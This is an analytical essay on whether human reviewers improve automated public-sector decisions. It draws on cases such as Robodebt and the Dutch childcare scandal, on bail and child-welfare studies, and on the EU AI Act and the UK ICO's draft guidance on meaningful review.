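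The software calculated income incorrectly. Entitlement to benefits depends on income in each fortnight, but tax records cover a whole year. Unless the person supplied other evidence, the software divided their yearly income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, when she earned nothing. The software would count her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and would charge her with a debt she did not owe.

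The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people by the time it abandoned this method in November 2019. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

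The commission's findings are stronger evidence for having officials check the facts than for having them approve the result. In the scheme's first year, before the automated version, staff worked through cases by hand and applied the same averaging, as instructed. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who noticed repeated errors, raised them with her managers and wrote to the head of the department in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years. Reviewers can correct a figure that breaks the rules, but they have little power when the rule itself is wrong and the people who set it are unwilling to listen.

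Australia made another, related mistake. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 job seekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law so that an official could decide whether to cancel, but the agencies had not built this human review into the system, and the software went on cancelling automatically.

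### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to estimate how likely each application for childcare benefit was to be wrong, and an official manually checked those with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) explains that the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. One of the factors that raised the score was not having Dutch nationality.

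An official in this position knows that something is supposed to be wrong but not what, so she can't dismiss the suspicion by checking the fact that caused it. She has to search the whole file, which often turns up a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, so even an innocent family's file might seem to confirm the flag. She also can't see that nationality contributed to the flag, so she can't object to the discrimination.

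Like the Dutch officials, the DWP's reviewers don't see their model's score. But they also get control cases, whereas a Dutch official knew that the model had flagged the application. Hiding the reasons for a flag seems to help only if the reviewer doesn't already assume that the flag means something.

The model was only part of the cause. The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who had made a small mistake must repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading until October 2019. Most parents who appealed lost, even though independent judges with time and full authority heard their cases. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The scandal is a poor example of rubber-stamping in the narrow sense, because many of the officials and judges examined the files but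 applied a harsh rule to people whom a discriminatory model had helped to select.

### Officials who went their own way

Judges in Kentucky were much more willing to depart from software recommendations. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. If the score was low or moderate, they were supposed to release the defendant without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that 29% of defendants were released without money bail at the first decision, compared with about 90% if judges had followed the recommendations.

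The law changed the judges' behaviour at first, but much of the effect faded over the next few years. Judges departed from the recommendations without studying each case at length. They often decided by phone after a short summary from a court officer, and a few words, such as "flight risk", were enough to justify the decision. Kentucky's judges are also elected, which made following a recommendation to release riskier for them than detaining the defendant. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can expect more public anger than one who detains someone harmless.

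*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, offers better evidence that officials can notice a machine's mistakes. It covers child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answered calls about possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault made the county's software calculate some of its inputs wrongly, so the workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. They did not know about the fault. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both those and the scores the workers had seen.

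The workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when the score was very high and they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommendation. They had the caller's account and could look up the family in the county's records, so they had information about the case that did not depend on the score.

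This evidence is unusually good because the fault produced wrong scores without anyone choosing the cases, and the workers were doing their real jobs. But a miscalculated score often conflicts with the facts the worker can see, as when a family with a long history gets a low score. Workers might be much worse at noticing a score that is correctly calculated but still misleading. Workers who resisted a wrong score also did not necessarily make the right decision about the child.

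Officials can also disagree with software by not using it. Spain's National Police adopted VeriPol, a program that analyses the text of complaints to identify false robbery reports. Officers ran 49,702 complaints through it in 2019 but only 3,762 in 2022, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). The force later dropped it. A University of Valencia report criticised the program for assuming that 57% of reports of violent robbery are false, a figure based on the number of robberies the police had failed to solve.

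The share of complaints analysed by the program that police judged to be false rose from about 5% in 2019 to about 14% in 2022. Officers may have started using the program only on complaints they already doubted. If so, it would have confirmed their suspicions more often, and agreement between officers and the program could have risen even as they lost interest in using it.

### When officials defer

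Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research has concentrated on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their circumstances. Her study of Polish job centres groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The other cases mostly support her emphasis on circumstances. Because they differ from each other in several ways at once, comparing them can suggest which conditions matter but can't measure their effects.

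| Case | What officials did | Evidence besides the output | What disagreement involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Reportedly changed about 0.6% of profiles | An interview with fixed answers | Restrictive rules; some managers prohibited it |
| RisCanvi | Matched it in at least 95% of cases, by an official's estimate | Colleagues' interviews with the prisoner | Formally free to disagree |
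| VioGén | Kept about 95% of scores | The woman's account | More protection to provide if they raised the score |
| Home Office IPIC | Accepted more than under the previous system | Immigration databases | An explanation, which acceptance did not need |
| Kentucky bail | Released 29% without money bail, against about 90% recommended | A short summary from a court officer | A few words of justification |
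| Allegheny County | Followed wrong scores less often | The call and the county's records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
| VeriPol | Mostly stopped using it | The complaint and the investigation | Apparently little |

Heavy caseloads probably encourage deference, but they don't always lead to it. Kentucky's judges decided quickly and still departed from most recommendations to release. People in a hurry tend to do whatever is easiest and safest for them. The easiest and safest choice for a clerk in a Polish job centre was to accept the profile, while for a judge it was to set bail as before. Whether hurried reviewers defer therefore depends on whom people will blame if something goes wrong.

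Evidence beyond the automated result matters a great deal, but only if officials can use it. The Allegheny workers heard the caller's story and could act on it. Polish clerks met the unemployed person but had to fit what they heard into the software's categories, and found it difficult to change the result. In the Dutch case, officials had the file but not the reason for the flag, so they could not check whether that reason was sound.

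Professional standing seems to help reviewers overrule software. A judge has a secure position and long experience of making the same decision without software, whereas a clerk's manager can forbid changes. But standing can't be the whole explanation, because Spanish police officers kept nearly all of VioGén's scores and largely abandoned VeriPol. The police have to complete a VioGén assessment when a woman reports violence, and the score determines what they do next. VeriPol was an extra step that an investigation could go ahead without. An officer who doubted VeriPol could stop using it, but one who doubted a VioGén score had to replace it with their own judgement and answer for the result.

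## Whether overrides make decisions better

Officials who override software can make decisions better or worse. Judges in Kentucky often departed from recommendations to release defendants, but that does not show whether they were right to do so. Researchers have to compare the outcomes of officials' decisions with what would have happened if the officials had followed the software, and they can usually observe only some of those outcomes.

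### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge detains a man whom the software would have released. The man can't miss a court date or commit a burglary while in jail, so nobody learns whether the software was right about him. Similarly, an office that refuses a claim as fraudulent may never learn that the claimant was honest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

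Studying only the people judges released can be misleading, because judges may have had good reasons for releasing them that aren't in the data, such as a relative who promised to drive the defendant to court. The released defendants would then be safer to release than detained defendants with the same score. A researcher who assumed the two groups were alike would underestimate the risk of releasing the detained group and make the software look better than it is.

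One solution is to study courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' results suggest how the people detained by strict judges would have behaved. Researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

Another solution is to randomise the advice. Suppose a judge sees a risk score in 1,000 randomly chosen hearings and no score in another 1,000. About the same number of defendants in each group would behave well if released, though nobody knows how many. If the judge releases 640 well-behaved people with the score and 620 without it, then about 20 fewer people were detained unnecessarily when the judge saw the score. Researchers can also count the released people who misbehave in each group. They can then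 work out how much the score changed the number of mistakes, even without knowing the total.

### Bail judges who did worse than the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used the random assignment of judges to study 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and details that the scores left out, such as a description of the charges or signs of mental illness. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

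A judge might override the software only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with decisions based on the score alone at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

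An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the score. On average, the judges' choices added 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this estimate is much less precise.

The other 10% of judges did better than the score. They also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants. The override rate would not have identified them, because judges who were likely good overrode the score about as often as judges who were likely bad. Experience made no clear difference either, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges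 also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Some judges seem to be better at overriding than others, since judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so it would be hard to let only them override.

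This is strong evidence against assuming that overrides help. It is hard to excuse the judges as pursuing other aims, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. However, they generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The study therefore doesn't show how well an official would do after a proper interview.

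Making judges follow the score more often doesn't necessarily help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers ran an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the court provided a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of first hearings. The score is based on age and nine facts about criminal history, and a formula turns it into a recommendation either to release the person without payment or to require cash bail.

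*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 arrests. The figures below come from the paper's counts.

| | Judge not shown the score | Judge shown the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the score favoured cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Cases in which the judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
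| Judge released without payment when the score favoured bail | 57% | 48% |
| Judge set bail when the score favoured release | 15% | 11% |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it somewhat more often but did not significantly change the number of mistakes. Following the score automatically would have led to cash bail for more people who would not have been arrested again if released without it.

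Whether the judge or the score did better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, they could not tell from the data which was better. In a longer 2024 version of the paper, they report that the judge was preferable even if an unnecessary bail order was only 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest for violent crime.

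This finding and the one from the study of mid-Atlantic judges can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the score to match each judge's leniency, while the Dane County analysis compared the judge with the score's actual recommendations, which were harsher. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the score did, but set bail for fewer of them, would do no better than the score in the first comparison but would impose less unnecessary bail in the second. Overrides can therefore correct a threshold that is too strict even if the judge is no better than the score at predicting who will reoffend. A county could also correct the threshold by changing the formula.

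Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, is much weaker than current models, and had only a dozen facts about each person, so the test is poor evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, gives two likely reasons why the score achieved so little. The score distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people, and bail may have made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released without payment but not if required to pay bail. The rest would act the same way under either decision. If so, many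 releases are counted as mistakes because the person was later arrested, even though bail would not have prevented the arrest.

Trials and court records elsewhere also show small effects. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection workers who did better with a score

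The best evidence in favour of human discretion comes from a US child protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial there, covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years.

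Grimon and Mills avoided much of the missing-outcomes problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates the family. Children in the group whose teams saw the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The agency did not investigate more families overall, so the teams seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate.

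They did not do this simply by investigating the children with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. For instance, a family with a long record might have a high score even though the father who caused most of the trouble had moved out. Grimon and Mills think the workers may also have considered whether an investigation would help, not only how much danger the child was in.

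The 21% is the benefit of giving people a score, but the case for human review depends on whether people who can correct the score do better than the score alone. The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the comparison statistically and found that workers with the score would probably have done better than the score alone. This finding is encouraging but less certain than the randomised result.

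The social workers had some advantages over the bail judges. They discussed each case as a group and looked up the family's records as they talked, whereas the judges generally decided from a single report. The trial can't separate the effects of these advantages, but it suggests that people with discretion over a score don't always do as badly as the judges did.

### What accuracy leaves out

Virginia's judges had aims that the state's risk score did not take into account. The state introduced the score in the early 2000s to help judges send fewer low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just above and just below the score's cutoff, who were otherwise much alike. The guidelines recommended an alternative to prison for those just below the cutoff, and this group received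 sentences about 23% shorter. But judges followed that recommendation less than half the time, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending.

Part of the reason was leniency towards young offenders. They get high scores because they reoffend more often, but courts have long treated them more leniently because they consider them less to blame. The score raised young offenders' chance of going to prison or jail by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had fully followed it, the increase would have been 15 points. In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strictly following the score would also have reduced incarceration overall.

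These lenient sentences would count as errors in a study that measured only reoffending, but not to someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. Data on reoffending can't settle that disagreement. But a belief in second chances doesn't excuse every override, because judges in Virginia were also more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

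In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, discretion had the opposite effect. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared child-welfare workers' decisions with those the county's risk score would have produced alone in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the share of reported children whom workers referred for investigation and the share they would have referred if they had followed the score.

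| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the county had the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers' discretion prevented most of the racial gap that the score would have caused, but it did little to reduce the gap that already existed, which was nearly the same before and after the county introduced the score. Workers seem to have focused more on current danger than on racial equality. An old prison record can raise a family's score, but one worker told the researchers that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post from GroupLens, a University of Minnesota research lab.

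A smaller gap could still be bad for children if workers had missed more of those in danger, and we can't tell from the study whether they did. With the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers were right for 46.5%. With the new data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

Even a stable figure would have been hard to interpret, because a decision counts as correct if it predicts whether the agency will later place the child in foster care. By this measure, a neglected child who stays at home did not need an investigation. Placement also depends partly on the original decision, since the agency is more likely to remove a child from a family it has investigated. The measure also leaves out the effect of an unnecessary investigation on a family.

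### When the software becomes more accurate

Whether a human reviewer improves decisions depends on how good the software is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks, according to Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*. The bail judges fit this pattern, and so do the social workers if their extra information made them better than the software at choosing which families to visit.

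The pattern follows from arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of correct outputs that they make wrong. Review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), that is, if *e* is greater than *s* / (*c* + *s*).

If reviewers correct 30% of the software's wrong outputs and wrongly change 1% of its correct ones, they reduce total errors as long as the software is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs as the software improves and the reviewers' rates stay the same.

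| Software's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 | 77% |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 | 61% |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 100 | 107 | 3% |

The same reviewers who removed about a fifth of the errors from poor software's output make good software's output worse, even though they are just as careful. Good software leaves them fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs they could wrongly change, so each override is more likely to be a mistake.

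Real reviewers would behave differently with better software. They might trust it more and override it less, which would turn fewer correct outputs into wrong ones. But they would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear and because better software may no longer make the obvious mistakes. If the share they caught fell from 30% to 15%, the software would have to be wrong more than about 6% of the time for review to reduce errors.

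The table also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose reviewers look only at refusals of a disability benefit, and we think refusing someone who qualifies is ten times worse than paying someone who doesn't. If the software is wrong in 1% of refusals, the 30 corrections count for 300 and the 99 mistaken awards for 99, so review is well worth having. It stays worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.3%. This partly answers Huq's argument that appeals can add more mistakes than they remove, but only for people who accept a similar weighting.

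How soon offices reach this point will depend on the kind of decision. Software that checks documents against a rule can get much more accurate as language models improve, but forecasts of what people will do may improve less. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better predictor for Virginia and could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. In the mid-Atlantic city, the simple score performed about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Officials who override such forecasts will keep finding plenty of errors, many of which nobody could have predicted.

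An average error rate can also hide cases where reviewers are still useful. Software that is wrong about 1% of all claimants may be wrong about 20% of those with incomplete records. Among 1,000 of these claimants, the reviewers in the table would correct 60 errors and introduce 8, even though they would introduce more errors than they corrected across the whole caseload. The error rate can also jump suddenly, as it did when a technical fault gave Allegheny's workers the wrong scores. An office that had removed its reviewers because the software was usually right would have nobody to notice such a fault.

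## What makes review effective

The EU's AI Act and the UK regulator's draft guidance both describe what reviewers need to correct software's errors, but neither sets a minimum time per case or a target for the share of errors caught. Experiments support some of the usual remedies for rubber-stamping better than others, and the most reliable ones use up much of the time that automation was meant to save.

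### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including helping public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits or examine visa and asylum applications.

Article 14 is mainly about the provider, meaning whoever develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as amended in July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

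- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias is probably the weakest of these. Clerks in Polish job centres could have known about automation bias and still accepted the software's profiles, because their managers discouraged changes. A provider can design a better screen, but it doesn't control the caseload or how managers treat reviewers who disagree with the software.

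Those are matters for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but the article doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record whether officials accepted each output, a regulator could use them to calculate the override rate, which was missing from reports of the Austrian job-seeker case. The article doesn't require deployers to calculate this rate.

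The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to pick people out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where governments are most likely to use the technology. One of the two can be the system's operator, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

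A second checker helps only if the two people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%, but if the same strong resemblance fools them both, the figure could stay close to 20%. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directions. This is a reason not to show the second checker what the first one decided. It doesn't count against the Act's requirement of separate checks, because the crews worked together.

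None of these duties apply yet. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Systems already on the market or in use by then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A benefits office that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

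### The UK regulator's criteria

The UK regulator's draft guidance pays more attention to what a reviewer does in each case. Its purpose is to help organisations tell whether a decision is solely automated under the UK's replacement for Article 22. According to the ICO, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
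- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every person, and the organisation should record what part the reviewer played. The criteria don't mention time, though reviewers need it to weigh the data in a file. The ICO calls the criteria non-exhaustive, so it could still add time.

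The guidance does not appear to be final. The ICO (2026) has closed its consultation, but the guidance's opening page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), describes it as a draft. On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

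The ICO's most detailed evidence about how organisations behave comes from private recruitment. More than 30 employers cooperated voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. But the ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates' answers.

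Organisations describe their oversight more favourably in surveys. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. Two-thirds reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures cover many uses of AI that involve no decisions about people, so they don't contradict the findings on recruitment. Still, asking organisations whether they check outputs is probably a poor way to find rubber-stamping, since most of the employers the ICO spoke to would also have said yes.

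### Training and explanations

Training can help if it lets people practise with software that fails. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not always enough. In the experiment with flight crews, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions, but no better at noticing problems that the software had failed to report.

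The EDPS recommends showing reviewers a sample of the system's past failures. A benefits office could find these in successful appeals. The experiments are a reason to prefer this to a lecture on automation bias, but they were small simulations and can't show whether the effect would last through years of routine work.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. They helped loan officers notice discrimination, but they also made people more likely to accept wrong predictions about glaucoma patients. The EDPS therefore also points to simpler models whose workings people can follow. That seems sensible, since an official can hardly question a rule she can't understand. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because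 they had too much information to take in.

An explanation is probably most useful when it helps the reviewer check for errors quickly, as with GPT-4's rejections of competition entries. For instance, it could point the reviewer to the payslip that shows the claimant's income.

### Judging the case first

An official who has to record a view before seeing the software's answer can't simply adopt that answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 participants. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice came with an ordinary explanation. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff who had to answer first might enter a careless answer to finish the step quickly.

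Deciding first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Judging a case before seeing the software's output therefore makes reviewers more independent, but not necessarily better at telling good outputs from bad ones. This approach suits cases where the software is often wrong and reviewers have information that the software lacks, as Austria's job advisers did. It is less suitable when the software is very accurate, because reviewers who disagreed more often would overturn more correct outputs.

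The radiologists took no longer when they had to answer before seeing the automated recommendation, but they would have read the X-ray anyway. A benefits official who has been approving recommendations in 30 seconds would take longer, because they would have to start reading the files.

### Planting known errors

To keep airport screeners alert when real threats are rare, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of bags at unpredictable times, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that similar technology could keep people engaged when they oversee automated decisions.

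Some experimental evidence supports this. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less ready to report one, not because they get worse at telling targets from other objects. Short periods of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people more ready to report targets when they became rare again, though this readiness also tends to bring more false alarms.

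Planted errors would be especially useful to a government office for measuring the catch rate, because the office would know in advance which outputs were wrong. If it adds 200 wrong outputs to the queue over a year and reviewers correct 60, its catch rate for errors of this kind is about 30%, give or take roughly 6 percentage points. It should also plant outputs it knows to be right, to see how many the reviewers wrongly change. At 15 minutes per file, an audit with 400 planted files would take 100 hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing the files.

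The catch rate shows how well reviewers find real errors only if the planted errors resemble them. An office could get a high rate by planting absurd errors, such as a claimant aged 150. Cases that claimants won on appeal contain more realistic errors, but somebody has already found those, so they may be easier to spot than errors nobody has found. The office should use copies of cases with changed details, so that no real claimant loses money when a reviewer misses a planted error.

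Ranking individual reviewers this way would also be unwise. If each sees only 20 planted errors, the margin of error grows to about 20 percentage points, and a manager could easily punish someone for bad luck.

The control cases in the UK's checks on benefit advances don't measure the catch rate, because the department doesn't know the right answers in advance. An agency could also test reviewers with planted errors before launching a system, which would provide some of the evidence required under Green's proposal for prior approval.

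The experiments cited here used images, so the case for planting errors in benefit or visa files still rests mostly on analogy. The case is fairly strong for planting them as a way to measure reviewers, because an office that plants realistic errors learns how often its reviewers catch them, whether or not the exercise makes reviewers more alert.

### Reasons for agreeing

At the Home Office, accepting a recommendation was easier than rejecting one. An office could avoid this by asking officials to give reasons for both.

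There is little direct evidence for this recommendation. The closest support comes from research on accountability, including the earlier finding that students made fewer errors with an automated aid if they expected to have to justify their accuracy. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares about how they reached the decision. Those conditions don't hold for an official who knows that her manager wants her to follow the software.

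Written reasons are also easy to produce without thinking. An official can copy the software's reasons or have a language model write new ones. The US personnel office's hiring guidance addresses part of this problem: it treats reasons that only restate the software's as a sign that the review isn't independent. A note of one fact the official checked in the file, with its page number, would be harder to fake because an auditor could look up the page. The note wouldn't prove that the official had considered the rest of the file.

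### What real review costs

Suppose an office makes 1 million decisions a year and a full-time reviewer works 1,650 hours. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the office needs 250,000 hours of review, or about 150 reviewers. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each decision, it needs about five reviewers.

| Time per decision | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8,333 | 5 |
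| 2 minutes | 33,333 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 83,333 | 51 |
| 15 minutes | 250,000 | 152 |

Suppose that before the office bought the software, its officials took 20 minutes to decide each case, which kept about 202 people busy. With a 15-minute review of every output, the software saves about 50 posts. With a 30-second review, it saves about 197. If the office promised its finance ministry anything close to the larger saving, it has committed itself to very short reviews, whatever instructions it gives reviewers.

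Thirty seconds isn't enough to read a medical report, though some decisions take only a minute to check. Good software can shorten a review by putting the relevant documents in order.

Regulators can use the same arithmetic to test an office's claims. If ten reviewers handle a million decisions, they have on average less than a minute for each, even if they do nothing else. A court assessing whether human involvement was meaningful could ask for the number of decisions and staff hours before it considers the training manual. These figures show the most time reviewers could have spent per decision on average, though not how they divided that time.

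### Sending only the uncertain cases

An office could have its reviewers focus on the cases where the software is least certain. Suppose the software gets 20,000 of the million decisions wrong (2%), and 12,000 of these errors are among the 100,000 least certain outputs. Suppose also that reviewers correct 30% of the wrong outputs they see and wrongly change 1% of the correct ones.

| What reviewers examine | Full-time reviewers at 15 minutes each | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
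|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Every output | 152 | 6,000 | 9,800 | 23,800 |
| A random tenth | 15 | 600 | 980 | 20,380 |
| The least certain tenth | 15 | 3,600 | 880 | 17,280 |

Here, 15 reviewers who see only the uncertain outputs reduce the number of errors, while 152 who see every output increase it. The smaller group does better because 12% of the uncertain outputs are wrong, compared with 2% of all outputs, so each override is more likely to be correct. Frequent errors may also help reviewers stay alert.

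The best evidence for this approach comes from medicine. In *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues used past mammograms to simulate a system that decided the clear cases and left the rest to radiologists. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the combination found a larger share of cancers than radiologists working alone, by 2.6 percentage points, and raised fewer false alarms. Follow-up records showed which women had cancer, whereas many government decisions have no comparable answer to train or test a system on.

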